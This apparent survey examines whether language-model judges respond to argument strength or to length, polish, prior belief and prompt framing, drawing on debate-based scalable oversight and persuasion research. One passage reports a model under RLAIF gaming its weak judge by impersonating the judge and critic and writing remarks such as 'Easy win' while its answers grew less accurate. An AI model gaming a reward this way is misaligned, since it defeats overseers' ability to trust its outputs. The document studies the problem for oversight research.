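# Do Language-Model Judges Weigh the Strength of Arguments? Argument Quality, Surface Features and the Framing of the Task

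## Model judges and the arguments put before them

A judge model is a language model used to assess text. It may score an essay, pick the better of two answers, or decide a disputed question after reading other models' arguments about it. Researchers call the practice "LLM-as-a-judge", where LLM stands for large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Its main attraction is scale. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) points out that a judge model can assess a large set of answers without human annotators and can give written reasons for each verdict.

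People who use a model judge's verdict usually want it to identify the right answer or the better-argued text. The judge may reach its verdict by weighing the reasons in the text, but it may also favour a text for being long and confident, or for reaching a conclusion the model already held. The score looks the same in every case, so only experiments can show how much of a verdict comes from the reasons.

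### What a judge receives and returns

*Justice or Prejudice?* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2024) represents the judge's input as an instruction $I$, a question $Q$ and a response $R$. The verdict is $y = \mathrm{LLM}(I, Q, R)$ when the judge scores a single response and $y = \mathrm{LLM}(I, Q, R_1, R_2)$ when it compares two.

The instruction defines most of a model judge's task. Under one scoring template in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, the model acts as an expert evaluator and writes out step-by-step reasoning before rating a response from 1 to 10 for helpfulness, accuracy and clarity. Under the comparison template, it sees two responses side by side and chooses the better one. For factual questions, where the judge may not know the answer, developers can add a reference answer to the prompt. Some judges rank a longer list, choose among fixed options or write a critique, and *Evaluating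 Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) counts all of these as model judgment.

The written reasons deserve some caution because they are also output from the model, and language models sometimes give misleading explanations of their own reasoning, as Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) note in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*. Ye and colleagues therefore alter the input in a controlled way and check whether the verdict changes.

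Judge models are most familiar from benchmarks, where they grade open-ended answers. Comparisons and scores tend to have different uses. According to *RealMath-Eval* (2026), developers rely on pairwise comparison to collect preference data, while grading against a rubric, feedback to students and reward modelling need a score that is meaningful on its own.

A judge's habits do the most damage when its verdicts are used as rewards. In reinforcement learning, a model produces many outputs, each output receives a numerical reward, and training makes the highly rewarded kind more likely. The reward is derived from human ratings in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) and from a judge model in reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF). Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, used RLAIF to train a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model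 on competition-style mathematics, with the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a fixed judge. They polled the judge eight times on each solution and used the share of favourable votes as the reward, so a solution with six favourable votes received 0.75. Except in a separate comparison run, they used the true answers only to measure the judge's errors, not to train the model.

### Two answers and a judge that cannot fully check them

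In one problem from those training runs, a boss brings a secretary nine letters during the day, in the order 1 to 9, and puts each new one on top of the pile. When there is time, the secretary types whichever letter is on top. At lunch the secretary mentions that letter 8 is done. In how many orders could the secretary type the remaining letters?

Suppose one model answers 128. Each of letters 1 to 7 is either still in the pile or not, which gives $2^7$ cases, and letter 9 arrives after lunch and gets typed first. A second model answers 704, on the ground that letter 9 may already be finished, or may arrive when the secretary has typed part of the pile. If $k$ of the first seven letters remain, letter 9 can take any of $k+1$ places in the order or be missing from it, so the count is

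$$\sum_{k=0}^{7} \binom{7}{k}(k+2) = 704.$$

The second model is right. A judge that could do the sum would not need help from either model, but a weaker judge has to rely largely on what the two models write. Researchers call the general problem of how a weaker overseer, human or machine, can supervise a system that is better at the task "scalable oversight". Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, look for training protocols that use the stronger system's own abilities to help its supervisor. Their experiments use weaker models as stand-ins for people. In their 2026 paper, Kenton and colleagues have in mind weaker models as the actual judges, since a developer might well use last year's model to judge next year's.

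In consultancy, a single model argues for one of the two answers, and the judge may question it before choosing. Michael and colleagues introduced it as a baseline and assigned the consultant the wrong answer half of the time. They meant consultancy to represent a worst case of RLHF, in which raters cannot tell true outputs from false ones, so training teaches the model to sound truthful whether or not it is. A milder version, open consultancy, lets the model argue for the answer it would have chosen itself. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) observes that a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is in much the same position as the judge of a consultancy.

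Debate adds an opponent. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed it as a zero-sum game with a human judge. Two models see a question and state their answers, then take turns making short statements up to a limit. The judge reads the exchange and names a winner. In the letter problem, the model defending 704 would use its turn to ask what happens if letter 9 arrives halfway through the afternoon. The judge then only has to see that nothing in the story rules this out, which is a much smaller task than working out the original sum.

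Debate is attractive because it follows a single path through the full case for an answer, which may be a tree of points and counterpoints too large to show anyone. Irving and colleagues hope that two strong opponents will choose the path that matters. Some later experiments assign each debater a side in advance, and others have one model propose a solution while a second criticizes it.

In the transcript that Kenton and colleagues print from their 2026 runs, the model, late in training, argued for 128 without an opponent. Much of its visible answer consisted of imagined approval from the judge and from an absent critic, with remarks such as "Easy win". The judge went over the subset argument, called the reasoning sound and voted for 128. It did not notice that it had placed letter 9 last in the typing order, while the solution had placed it first.

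### Why the better case has to win

Irving and colleagues base their proposal on the claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If so, the best strategy for a model is to tell the truth and look for details its opponent missed. But a refutation only works if the judge recognises it. Irving and colleagues worry that if a debater opens with a falsehood the judge already believes, nothing the other side offers may change the judge's mind. They also say that whether the claim holds in a given setting is an empirical question, and later experiments have given mixed results.

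*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) distinguishes two ways a judge can treat what a critic writes. The judge can take it as a claim to verify and go back to the problem to see whether the alleged flaw exists, or take it as testimony and summarise who said what. A judge that does the second reduces the objection about letter 9 to a report that the critic disagrees. A bad objection would produce the same report, so the strength of the objection cannot affect the verdict.

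A weakness in the judge does more harm in training than on a benchmark, because training repeatedly rewards the model for exploiting it, and the model adapts. In the 2026 runs without an opponent, the model began to use authoritative language and to insert commentary in the voice of the judge or the critic. About 90% of its solutions contained such impersonation by 30% of the way through training. Reward kept rising while the accuracy of the final answers fell. From the start, the judge's prompt had included an instruction to ignore persuasive language.

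An opponent does not remove the problem, because the same judge determines its reward. In preliminary runs where the critic had no word limit, its critiques grew much longer and it soon won on almost every problem, which Kenton and colleagues attribute to the judge's bias toward length. Word limits curbed this but left the critic less room to explain a subtle error. Authoritative language, shortcuts and impersonation appeared together in highly rewarded wrong answers, and the researchers say they do not fully understand which of these behaviours matter in individual solutions. The runs therefore show that the judge was exploitable, but they are weaker evidence about how much confident wording by itself raised the reward.

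Elasky and colleagues point out that when a judge approves a wrong answer, it teaches the model that flawed reasoning is acceptable, whereas rejecting a right answer only withholds some reward. On that view, a judge used for training should err towards being too hard to persuade rather than too easy.

### Four things that can move a verdict

Argument strength is how well the reasons and evidence support the conclusion, regardless of presentation. It is easily confused with whether the conclusion is true. Ye and colleagues give two arguments for the true claim that 3.8 is greater than 3.11. The first is that 0.8 is greater than 0.11. The second is that 3.8 has fewer digits and must therefore be larger. Only the first supports the claim. The strength effect is the change in score or verdict when a strong argument replaces a weak one and everything else stays fixed.

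A surface feature is a property that can change while the reasons stay the same, such as length, formatting, order or a confident tone. Ye and colleagues test whether such features influence a judge by having another model rewrite a response, for instance by padding it or adding an invented book citation, with the requirement that its correctness not change. If $g(R)$ is the rewritten response, the surface effect is the difference between the judge's outputs $\mathrm{LLM}(I, Q, g(R))$ and $\mathrm{LLM}(I, Q, R)$.

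Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, separated style from truth more carefully than most. They generated debates about detective stories with known culprits, then rewrote one side to exploit a particular bias. Human judges tended to favour the rewritten side, and this can't be because that side was right, since it sometimes accused the culprit and sometimes an innocent suspect. However, two of the rewrites are not pure surface changes in the sense used here, because the wordier version of an argument also adds a supporting reason, and another rewrite introduces logical fallacies, which changes the reasoning itself.

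A judge model's prior belief is what it believes about the disputed claim before it reads any argument. The transcript doesn't record this belief, so researchers have to measure it separately or design the experiment to remove it. Michael and colleagues used questions about science fiction stories that their human judges had not read, and in 91% of the debates the judge's opening estimate was between 45% and 55%. Kenton and colleagues (2024) instead included a condition in which the judge answered without seeing any arguments. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, recorded each judge's answer and confidence before and after the debate. They also arranged for about half of the judges to start from a false general belief about the topic, so that they could test whether debate misleads judges as well as whether it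 corrects them.

Task framing is how the prompt describes the job. It includes the job's purpose, the judge's role, the wording and the criterion, which is the property the judge has to assess. Irving and colleagues already saw that a debate needs such instructions, and suggested awarding the win to whoever said the most useful true thing. They also cited research in which people scored higher on science tests when the instructions directed their attention to knowledge rather than belief. In the notation above, changing the framing changes $I$ but not $Q$ or $R$.

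None of these influences is an error in every setting. If a prompt asks for a rating of clarity, presentation is part of what the judge should assess. Prior belief is a harder case. Whether its influence is an error depends on whether the judge is asked to decide what is true or how well someone argued.

A judge deciding whether a claim is true ought to use what it already knows. Suppose it gives the claim a 95% chance of being true, or odds of 19 to 1. It then reads a piece of counterevidence that would be three times as likely to turn up if the claim were false. Under Bayes' rule, which multiplies the prior odds by the weight of the new evidence, the odds fall to 19 to 3, or about 86%. The verdict is still "true", although the judge has given the argument the correct weight. An unchanged verdict is therefore poor evidence that a judge ignored what it read, and a change in its confidence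 is more informative. Likewise, a judge that knows the answer to the letter problem is 704 should keep that answer, however well somebody defends 128.

A grader assessing how well someone argued should set aside any knowledge of whether the conclusion is true. An essay for a false conclusion can be better reasoned than an essay for a true one, and an essay should get the same mark whether the grader thinks its conclusion is 95% or 5% likely to be true. Belief bias is psychologists' term for the tendency to judge an argument by whether one already accepts its conclusion.

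Prompts do not always separate the question of whether an answer is correct from the question of whether the argument for it is adequate. In their 2026 experiments, Kenton and colleagues instructed the judge to decide only whether the final answer was correct. A flawed derivation can still reach the right number, so finding a flaw does not settle that question, and the judge may have to solve the problem itself. But the same prompt also told the judge to mark a solution incorrect if it cited an advanced theorem without proving it, so a solution with the right answer could be rejected for insufficient support.

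## Measuring how much an argument's strength moves a verdict

To measure how far a strong argument moves a judge, researchers must first decide, independently of the judge, which arguments are strong. This is much of the difficulty, because they use "argument quality" for several different properties, and some definitions already include the effect on the reader that an experiment is meant to measure.

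### What "argument quality" has meant

*Computational Argumentation Quality Assessment in Natural Language* (Wachsmuth, Naderi and colleagues, 2017) draws on rhetoric and argumentation theory to divide argument quality into logical, rhetorical and dialectical parts. Logical quality, or cogency, requires acceptable premises that are relevant to the conclusion and together sufficient to draw it. Rhetorical quality, or effectiveness, is success in persuading the target audience, and it depends on credibility, emotional appeal, clarity, appropriate style and the order of presentation. Dialectical quality, or reasonableness, requires an argument to help resolve the dispute in a way the audience can accept and to answer foreseeable objections.

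Their example is an argument against the death penalty: everyone has an inalienable right to life, even murderers, and an execution violates that right. The wording is clear and the conclusion follows. But a reader with a particular murder in mind may reject the first premise, and another may think a different issue should decide the debate. Both could accept the logic and remain unpersuaded.

Cogency, and specifically its relevance and sufficiency criteria, comes closest to how well the reasons support the conclusion. Cogency also includes acceptability, which is harder to separate from prior belief. A premise is acceptable if it is rationally worthy of belief, and a judge can only use its own beliefs to decide that. Its prior beliefs can therefore affect how it assesses the premises even when it successfully ignores what it thinks of the conclusion.

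The taxonomy has no entry for "strength" because Wachsmuth and colleagues found the term too unclear. They cite the philosopher Chaïm Perelman and his co-author, who asked whether a strong argument is one that persuades its audience or one that ought to. Some work on essay scoring takes the first view and defines argument strength by how many readers the essay would persuade. *Towards a Perspectivist Turn in Argument Quality Assessment* (2025), a survey of argument-quality datasets, describes the quality dimensions as focused on well-reasoned argument rather than an audience's opinion of it. However, the definitions of effectiveness and reasonableness that it restates both mention the target audience. If strength means persuading readers, then strong arguments persuade readers by definition, and no experiment could find otherwise.

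### Petty and Cacioppo's strong and weak messages

Psychologists faced this problem decades before anyone used a language model as a judge. In *The Elaboration Likelihood Model of Persuasion*, Petty and Cacioppo (1986) wanted to explain why persuasion research produced contradictory results. For instance, an expert source made a message more persuasive in some experiments, had no effect in others and made it less persuasive in a few.

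Petty and Cacioppo argued that the effect depends on how carefully people think about the message, which they called elaboration. Someone who cares about the topic, knows something about it and is free of distraction will examine the arguments and respond mostly to their merits. They called this the central route. A person who lacks the motivation or the ability to do this takes the peripheral route and relies on simple cues, such as an attractive speaker or the number of arguments. The routes are two ends of a continuum, and the model predicts that cues matter less and argument quality matters more as scrutiny increases.

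To test this, an experimenter needs a strong message and a weak one. The best-known set consists of eighteen short arguments, nine strong and nine weak, for making American students pass a comprehensive exam before they graduate. *A Normative And Empirical Approach To Petty And Cacioppo's 'Strong' And 'Weak' Arguments* (2002) quotes a strong one, which cites a five-year study at Duke University where average grades rose by 31% after the exam was introduced, compared with 8% at similar schools without one. In one of the weak arguments, the claimed benefit is that the exam makes students more anxious.

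Petty and Cacioppo had sorted these messages by pretest. They asked people to think carefully about each message, then classed it as strong if it produced mostly favourable thoughts and weak if it produced mostly unfavourable ones. O'Keefe, in *Argumentation studies and dual-process models of persuasion*, objected that this defines argument quality by its persuasive effect, so the prediction that careful readers will find strong messages more persuasive can't fail. If an experiment had found no difference, the researchers would have concluded that they had chosen their messages badly. In an earlier book, he compared the finding to the statement that bachelors are unmarried, which is true by definition.

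The objection leaves part of the theory testable. The pretest only determines what happens when people think carefully, so experiments could still disprove the claim that the gap between strong and weak messages shrinks when people are distracted or indifferent. But the experiments cannot show that good reasoning is what persuades people. O'Keefe points out that even careful readers tend to give a single example too much weight relative to a statistical summary of many cases. A pretest could therefore class a message as strong because of a well-chosen anecdote.

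The arguments classed as "weak" were no more uniform. Hoeken, Hornikx and Linders (2020), in *The Importance and Use of Normative Criteria to Manipulate Argument Quality*, reviewed those used in published studies. Some promised a less attractive benefit than their strong counterparts, and others promised a consequence that was irrelevant to the participants. In some, the consequence was plainly undesirable, as with the anxious students, so the "weak" argument supported the other side. A reader could like such an argument less without noticing any flaw in its reasoning.

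Areni and Lutz (1988), in *The role of argument quality in the elaboration likelihood model*, divided argument quality into two components. "Argument strength" is how probable it is that the proposal leads to the stated consequence, and "argument valence" is how desirable that consequence is. Participants rated the exam arguments on both, and the strong and weak sets differed only in valence.

### What an independent standard looks like

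O'Keefe's remedy is an "independently-motivated account" of argument quality, which separates good arguments from bad without reference to how readers react. He thought this was possible without a complete theory of argument, since people can agree that one argument is better than another while disagreeing about how to describe the general rule.

The 2002 study used one such account, a method by Schellens and Verhoeven that sorts arguments into types and lists questions to ask about each type. For an argument that explains a rise in grades by harder work, one question is whether another explanation is plausible. Two analysts applied the questions to all eighteen exam arguments. The answers counted against the argument 25.3% of the time in the weak set and 3.1% in the strong set. So the original strong arguments were better, as O'Keefe had suspected from reading them. They were better in both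 of Areni and Lutz's senses, which suggests that the participants in the 1988 experiment had missed the faults in the reasoning.

Hoffmann and Catrambone argue more modestly that one can at least identify objectively bad arguments, and they give eight criteria for doing so. That may be enough for an experiment, since the weak version of an argument only has to be clearly worse than the strong one.

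Someone also has to label the strength of arguments before a judge model reads them, and independently of that judge. Labels from another language model are only partly independent, because two models with similar training may both rate the same kind of prose highly. Their agreement would then look like sensitivity to argument strength.

### Four experimental designs

Judge models are most often compared with human ratings. Researchers collect arguments, write guidelines for each criterion and have several people score every text independently. They combine these scores and check how closely the model's scores or rankings follow them. Wachsmuth and colleagues had three experts score 320 posts from debate websites from 1 to 3 on fifteen dimensions. *Rhetoric, Logic, and Dialectic* (2020) extended the approach to 5,285 arguments, using cogency, effectiveness and reasonableness as the main dimensions.

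Human raters often disagree about the quality of an argument. Wachsmuth and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's α, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement. Even the two experts who agreed most had an α of 0.44 for cogency, 0.26 for emotional appeal and 0.51 for overall quality. When the three experts rated the effectiveness of one post about plastic water bottles on a three-point scale, each gave a different score. If a judge model matches such ratings imperfectly, the model may have made mistakes, or the ratings may be noisy.

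A bigger problem for measuring the effect of strength is that arguments that are good in one respect tend to be good in others. In the same corpus, ratings of cogency and effectiveness had a correlation of 0.81, so a judge that responded only to whatever makes a post persuasive would agree quite well with the experts about cogency. "Overall quality" is a worse standard still, since *Intrinsic Quality Assessment of Arguments* (2020) describes it as a "subjective weighting" of the other fourteen dimensions, style included. Human ratings do reflect more than whether the rater felt persuaded. When Schellens, Šorm and colleagues interviewed laypeople about why they found some arguments stronger than others, their reasons drew partly on general criteria from informal logic. But agreement with human raters mainly shows that a judge could replace them, and gives much less evidence about what in the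 text produced the score.

Minimal pairs are better at isolating what changes a verdict. The experimenter makes a small change that weakens an argument's support for its conclusion and keeps everything else the same. If the judge scores the two versions differently, the change caused the difference. *A Normative And Empirical Approach To Petty And Cacioppo's 'Strong' And 'Weak' Arguments* includes nearly this kind of experiment, with sixty Dutch students and an invented oral exam for graduates. In the strong text, grades rose by 34% at a university with the exam. The weak text added a rival explanation for the rise, that the university had replaced all its lectures with tutorials in the same period. It also cited a teacher instead of the Ministry of Education for the improvement in teachers' qualities, and a single hotel and catering school instead of two universities as evidence of higher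 starting salaries.

The strong text did no better than the weak one, even among students who believed they would have to sit the exam. With fifteen readers in each group, that result alone would be weak evidence. But the students also wrote down their thoughts, and only 2 of the 302 thoughts mentioned any of the planted weaknesses, so the students seem not to have noticed them. A judge model that shows no strength effect might also have missed the flaw, or it might have seen the flaw and given it no weight. Asking the model in a separate run to list the flaws in the text would help distinguish these cases, which the score alone cannot do.

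The Dutch texts also show how hard it is to vary only the strength of an argument. The sentence about tutorials makes the weak text longer, so a judge that favors longer texts might have preferred it for that reason. An experimenter could fix this by adding a sentence to the strong text that doesn't affect the argument's strength. Swapping the ministry for a teacher is harder to classify. It removes a prestigious name, which is a surface feature if the name adds no information, but it also replaces a more credible source with one who is praising himself. O'Keefe argues that trusting an expert can be rational for someone who has no time to check the details. An experimenter who wants to isolate the effect of strength does better to keep the source the same in both texts, or to vary it separately.

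Using questions with known answers, such as the letter problem, avoids the need to rate arguments. The experimenter has models argue for the right answer and for a wrong one, then counts how often the judge chooses correctly. A developer who relies on the judge ultimately wants to know this accuracy. But it measures the effect of argument strength only indirectly, because the argument for the right answer can be weak and the judge may already know the answer, so the experimenter also needs a comparison run without arguments. A further improvement is to compare a sound derivation with one that contains an invalid step but reaches the same number.

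Factorial designs vary strength and surface separately within one experiment. For each topic the experimenter proceeds as follows.

1. Write a strong argument and a weak one for the same conclusion, with the difference confined to the support they give.
2. Produce a plain and a polished version of each, which makes four texts.
3. Have people who don't know the purpose of the experiment check that polishing left the reasons intact.
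4. Give the judge each text many times under the same prompt, or all the pairs in both orders.
5. Average the results over many topics.

The strength effect is then the average over the plain pair and the polished pair, and the surface effect is the average over the strong pair and the weak pair. All four arguments support the same conclusion, so a prior belief about it can't favour one over another. Treating these properties separately predates judge models. In *The Effects of Cognitive Elaboration, Valid Arguments, Evidence and Message Style*, Reynolds (1986) considered argument validity, strength of evidence and style as distinct ways a persuasive message can vary.

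Software can help check an argument's surface features. *Persuasion Index* (Gong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses word lists and simple rules to score a text on fifteen rhetorical dimensions. For many features the score is $1 - e^{-0.5r}$, where $r$ is the number of matches per hundred tokens (words or pieces of words), so two matches per hundred tokens give about 0.63 and each further match adds less. Gong and colleagues stress that the scores do not determine whether a claim is true or an argument good. The scores also don't measure surface features alone, because the index counts statistics and named sources as rhetorical cues, and these may be a text's actual evidence.

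### A model of a pairwise verdict

When a judge compares two texts, a simple statistical model can keep the different influences apart:

$$P(A \text{ wins}) = \sigma\big(b_q\,\Delta\text{strength} + b_s\,\Delta\text{surface} + b_p\,\Delta\text{prior} + o\big).$$

Here $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$ turns any number into a probability. Zero becomes 50%, positive numbers favour text A and negative ones favour text B.

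Each $\Delta$ is the value for A minus the value for B. $\Delta\text{strength}$ comes from the independent standard, for example 1 when A is the strong version and B the weak one. $\Delta\text{surface}$ is the difference in polish, length or whatever feature the experimenter altered. $\Delta\text{prior}$ is how much more plausible the judge found A's conclusion than B's before reading, and is zero when both texts argue for the same conclusion. The coefficients $b_q$, $b_s$ and $b_p$ are the weights to estimate. When A comes first, the order term $o$ is positive if the judge favours the first text.

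Suppose that $b_q = 1$, $b_s = 0.5$ and $o = 0.3$ (invented numbers), and that a judge compares a strong, plain argument with a weak, polished one for the same conclusion. If the strong argument comes first, the sum is $1 - 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.8$ and the judge picks the strong argument 69% of the time. If it comes second, the order term is subtracted, so the sum is $1 - 0.5 - 0.3 = 0.2$ and the judge picks it only 55% of the time. Averaging the sums from both orders gives 0.5, which doesn't depend on $o$.

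This is a version of the Bradley-Terry model, a standard way to turn pairwise results into a ranking. Bradley-Terry gives every item a positive score $\gamma$ and sets

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{\gamma_i}{\gamma_i + \gamma_j}.$$

Substituting $\gamma_i = e^{s_i}$ turns the right-hand side into $\sigma(s_i - s_j)$. The ordinary Bradley-Terry model estimates a single number $s_i$ for each argument, which is enough to rank them. *Argument Quality Assessment with Large Language Models* (Ocampo, Nyiranziza and Ceolin, 2026) uses it for this purpose. The model above splits $s_i$ into strength, surface and prior belief, then adds a term for order. This split is needed to tell whether a text is at the top of the ranking because it is well argued or because it is well formatted.

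Bayes' rule provides a benchmark for the prior term. Let $\Delta\text{prior}$ be the logarithm of the judge's prior odds that A's conclusion is true and B's false, let $\Delta\text{strength}$ be the logarithm of how strongly the evidence favours A, and let the output be the judge's stated confidence in A's conclusion. A judge that follows Bayes' rule then has $b_q = b_p = 1$ and everything else at zero. In the earlier case of 19-to-1 odds and threefold counterevidence, the sum is $2.94 - 1.10 = 1.84$, which again gives 86%. A judge that grades only how well someone argued should have $b_p = 0$. The benchmark applies only to stated confidence, because a judge that always picks the likelier side would choose A every time here, not 86% of the time.

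The model describes only a judge's verdicts, not how a language model reaches them. In ordinary text, stronger arguments are often better written too, so $\Delta\text{strength}$ and $\Delta\text{surface}$ are correlated and their effects can't be separated. A factorial design removes this problem by including strong arguments in plain prose and weak arguments in polished prose. A judge that answers more erratically will also have smaller coefficients overall, so the ratio $b_q/b_s$ is a safer way to compare two judges or two prompts than either coefficient alone.

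The equation also has no term for the interaction between strength and surface features, though one could add their product. The elaboration likelihood model predicts that $b_q$ will be higher and $b_s$ lower in conditions where readers think harder. O'Keefe notes that a rival theory, Chaiken's heuristic-systematic model, allows readers to weigh arguments and rely on surface cues at the same time, with the two effects adding up. The coefficients could be used to investigate whether either theory carries over from people to judge models, which is still an open question.

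### A worked example

The following scores are invented. In a factorial design, a judge rates each of the four versions of an argument from 1 to 10, once when prompted to check its quality and once when prompted to say how enjoyable it is. Each score is an average over many topics.

| Version | Quality-check prompt | Enjoyment prompt |
|---|---:|---:|
| Strong, plain | 6.0 | 5.8 |
| Weak, plain | 4.5 | 5.2 |
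| Strong, polished | 6.6 | 7.0 |
| Weak, polished | 5.5 | 6.6 |

Under the quality-check prompt, the strong argument scores $6.0 - 4.5 = 1.5$ points higher than the weak one when both are plain and $6.6 - 5.5 = 1.1$ points higher when both are polished, so the strength effect averages 1.3. Polish adds 0.6 points to the strong argument and 1.0 to the weak one, so the surface effect averages 0.8. The weak argument gains more, perhaps because polish hides some of its faults. An experimenter who tested only polished texts would have underestimated the strength effect.

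Under the enjoyment prompt, the strength effect falls to 0.5, the average of 0.6 and 0.4. The surface effect rises to 1.3, the average of 1.2 and 1.4.

The average of all four scores also rises between the prompts, from 5.65 to 6.15, but this rise doesn't measure how the judge weighs the arguments. Suppose a third prompt only made the judge more generous, adding 0.5 to every score it gave under the quality check. The scores would be 6.5, 5.0, 7.1 and 6.0, which also average 6.15, but the strength effect would still be 1.3 and the surface effect still 0.8. Pairwise verdicts avoid this problem because an equal bonus for both texts doesn't change the difference between them.

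A smaller strength effect is not conclusive either, because some prompts might lead a judge to use a narrower part of the scale. If every score moved halfway towards the average, the strength effect would fall from 1.3 to 0.65 and the surface effect from 0.8 to 0.4, but their ratio would stay at about 1.6. Under the enjoyment prompt the ratio is about 0.4, which this kind of narrowing alone would not produce.

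The ranking of the two texts reverses between prompts. Under the quality check, the strong plain argument scores 6.0 and the weak polished one 5.5, but under the enjoyment prompt they score 5.8 and 6.6. Scoring every text more generously or compressing the scale can't produce this reversal, because both preserve the ranking. With real data, an experimenter would still need to show that the reversal holds across topics and repeated runs and isn't caused by a few unstable scores.

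## How well judges tell strong arguments from weak ones

Researchers who first tested whether language models can judge arguments often asked the models only to pick a winner. In *Can Language Models Recognize Convincing Arguments?*, Rescala, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2024) gave models an exchange between two debaters and had them predict who won. A debater can win with poor arguments if the opponent's are worse, so a correct prediction reveals little about how good the judge thinks either side's arguments are. In *Debatable Intelligence*, Sternlicht, Gera and colleagues (2025) call the choice of a winner a coarse measure that hides much of the information in a debate. Later researchers have asked for graded scores or asked about each quality separately, which makes it easier to see where a judge goes wrong.

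### Scoring whole speeches

Sternlicht and colleagues used 631 opening speeches on 76 debate topics, averaging about 600 words each. An earlier team had collected them to evaluate Project Debater, an IBM system built to argue against people. Expert human debaters delivered 152 of the speeches. Automatic systems produced the others, some by stringing together arguments that people had written and some with GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019. Fifteen experienced annotators read each speech and rated from 1 to 5 how far they agreed that it was a good opening speech for its side.

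The 23 judge models received nearly the same instructions. They included several sizes of Qwen2.5 and Llama 3, along with Claude 3.5, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3, o3-mini and o4-mini. To see whether a model could stand in for a person, Sternlicht and colleagues took pairs of annotators, replaced one of the two with the model and measured agreement again. Their measure was a weighted form of Cohen's kappa,

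$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the observed rate of agreement and $p_e$ is the rate expected by chance. Kappa has the same scale as Krippendorff's α, with 0 for chance-level agreement, and the weighted version gives partial credit for near misses. Some models agreed with the remaining annotator about as well as another person did, and Qwen2.5-72B agreed better.

They also used Kendall's tau, which compares rankings. Ties aside, it is the share of pairs of speeches that the judge and the annotators put in the same order, minus the share they put in opposite orders. Larger models generally came closer to the ranking by average human rating, with a jump at about 7 billion parameters. However, o3 did poorly for such a capable model. Most of the larger models did slightly better when asked for a short justification before the score.

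Kappa and tau sometimes rank models differently. Llama-3.1-8B has a higher kappa than Llama-3.1-70B but a lower tau, probably because kappa also depends on which parts of the scale a judge uses. Models above 7 billion parameters generally scored speeches lower than people did. Qwen2.5-72B gave the expert debaters about 4 on average, as the annotators did, but it gave the GPT-2 speeches about 1.5, almost two points lower than the annotators did.

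Sternlicht and colleagues suggest that strong judges draw sharper distinctions than people, and that averaging fifteen ratings smooths out the extremes of individual annotators. Averaging can't explain a two-point gap, because it narrows the spread of ratings without changing the mean for a whole group of speeches. Sternlicht and colleagues also point out that the GPT-2 speeches may flow better but argue worse than the strung-together ones. Qwen2.5-72B's ratings were closer to the annotators' on the strung-together speeches, so it may have marked down weak arguments in fluent prose more heavily than people did. That would mean that argument strength affected its ratings more than theirs. This explanation is tentative, because the groups of speeches differ in many other ways, and each rating covers style, relevance and factual accuracy as well as argument strength.

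Some of the agreement on ranking may also come from easy cases. Placing an expert debater above GPT-2 counts toward that agreement, but it is much easier than ranking two competent speeches.

Sternlicht and colleagues then had GPT-4.1 write 152 new speeches and gave them to five of the judges that had agreed best with people. All five rated the new speeches above those of the human experts, though there were no human ratings for comparison. The judges included Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama-3.3-70B, so a model's preference for its own writing can't fully explain the result. GPT-4.1 wrote in tidy paragraphs, with an opening, three arguments and a summary, whereas the human speeches were transcripts of people talking. In its written justifications, Llama-3.3-70B mostly praised the new speeches for being coherent and clear. Rewriting the transcripts as clean prose with the same arguments would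 show how much of the preference depended on form.

### Choosing between two arguments

Ocampo and colleagues gave judges the narrower task of comparing short arguments, using 1,271 from an online debate portal. Crowdworkers had already compared 13,952 pairs of these arguments, with both arguments in a pair on the same topic. For each pair, they chose the better argument, or a tie, on logical, rhetorical and dialectical quality. Twelve open-weight models from the Mistral, Llama 3, Qwen2.5, OLMo 2 and Command R families, with 7 to 104 billion parameters, then judged the same pairs. The simplest prompt contained only the question, such as which argument was "logically stronger". A second prompt added three labelled examples from the same topic. A third listed questions to consider, such as which argument's premises did more to justify its conclusion.

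Llama-3.3-70B with the labelled examples did best. Its kappa was 0.493, and the scores derived from its choices had a correlation of 0.327 to 0.477 with the human-derived scores, depending on the type of correlation. Ocampo and colleagues call this moderate. The figures below, from their results, are averages over the three qualities.

| Judge | Same choice as the crowdworker | Reported kappa | Rank correlation (Spearman) |
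|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama-3.3-70B, with examples | 52.9% | 0.49 | 0.48 |
| Qwen2.5-72B, plain prompt | 50.8% | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| OLMo-2-7B, with examples | 44.5% | 0.40 | −0.10 |
| Mistral-22B, plain prompt | 42.9% | 0.38 | −0.09 |
| Always answering "A" | 46.9% | 0.43 | 0.12 |
| Random answers | 35.8% | 0.29 | −0.01 |

The kappas that Ocampo and colleagues report seem too high. They give 0.43 for a rater that always answers "A", but the standard Cohen's kappa for such a rater is exactly zero, because all of its agreement is due to chance. The crowdworkers chose A about 47% of the time, B about 40% and a tie about 13%, so a model that answered in the same proportions would agree with them by chance in about $0.47^2 + 0.40^2 + 0.13^2 \approx 40\%$ of cases. Llama's 52.9% agreement would then correspond to a kappa of roughly $(0.53 - 0.40)/(1 - 0.40) \approx 0.22$. This is only an estimate,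 as Llama's own proportions may differ, but it suggests that the reported 0.493 greatly overstates how much better than chance the model does.

The correlations with the human ranking are more informative. Always answering "A" produces a ranking that barely correlates with it, so Llama's correlation of 0.48 reflects some ability to tell the arguments apart. OLMo-2-7B and Mistral-22B answered "B" too often to give a useful ranking. Their rankings correlated slightly negatively with the human one, even though their reported kappas were about 0.4.

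It is unclear how much better any judge could have done. Only one crowdworker compared each pair, so we can't measure how well two people would agree. The low agreement among the experts who rated Wachsmuth and colleagues' posts suggests that the highest achievable score may be well below 1.

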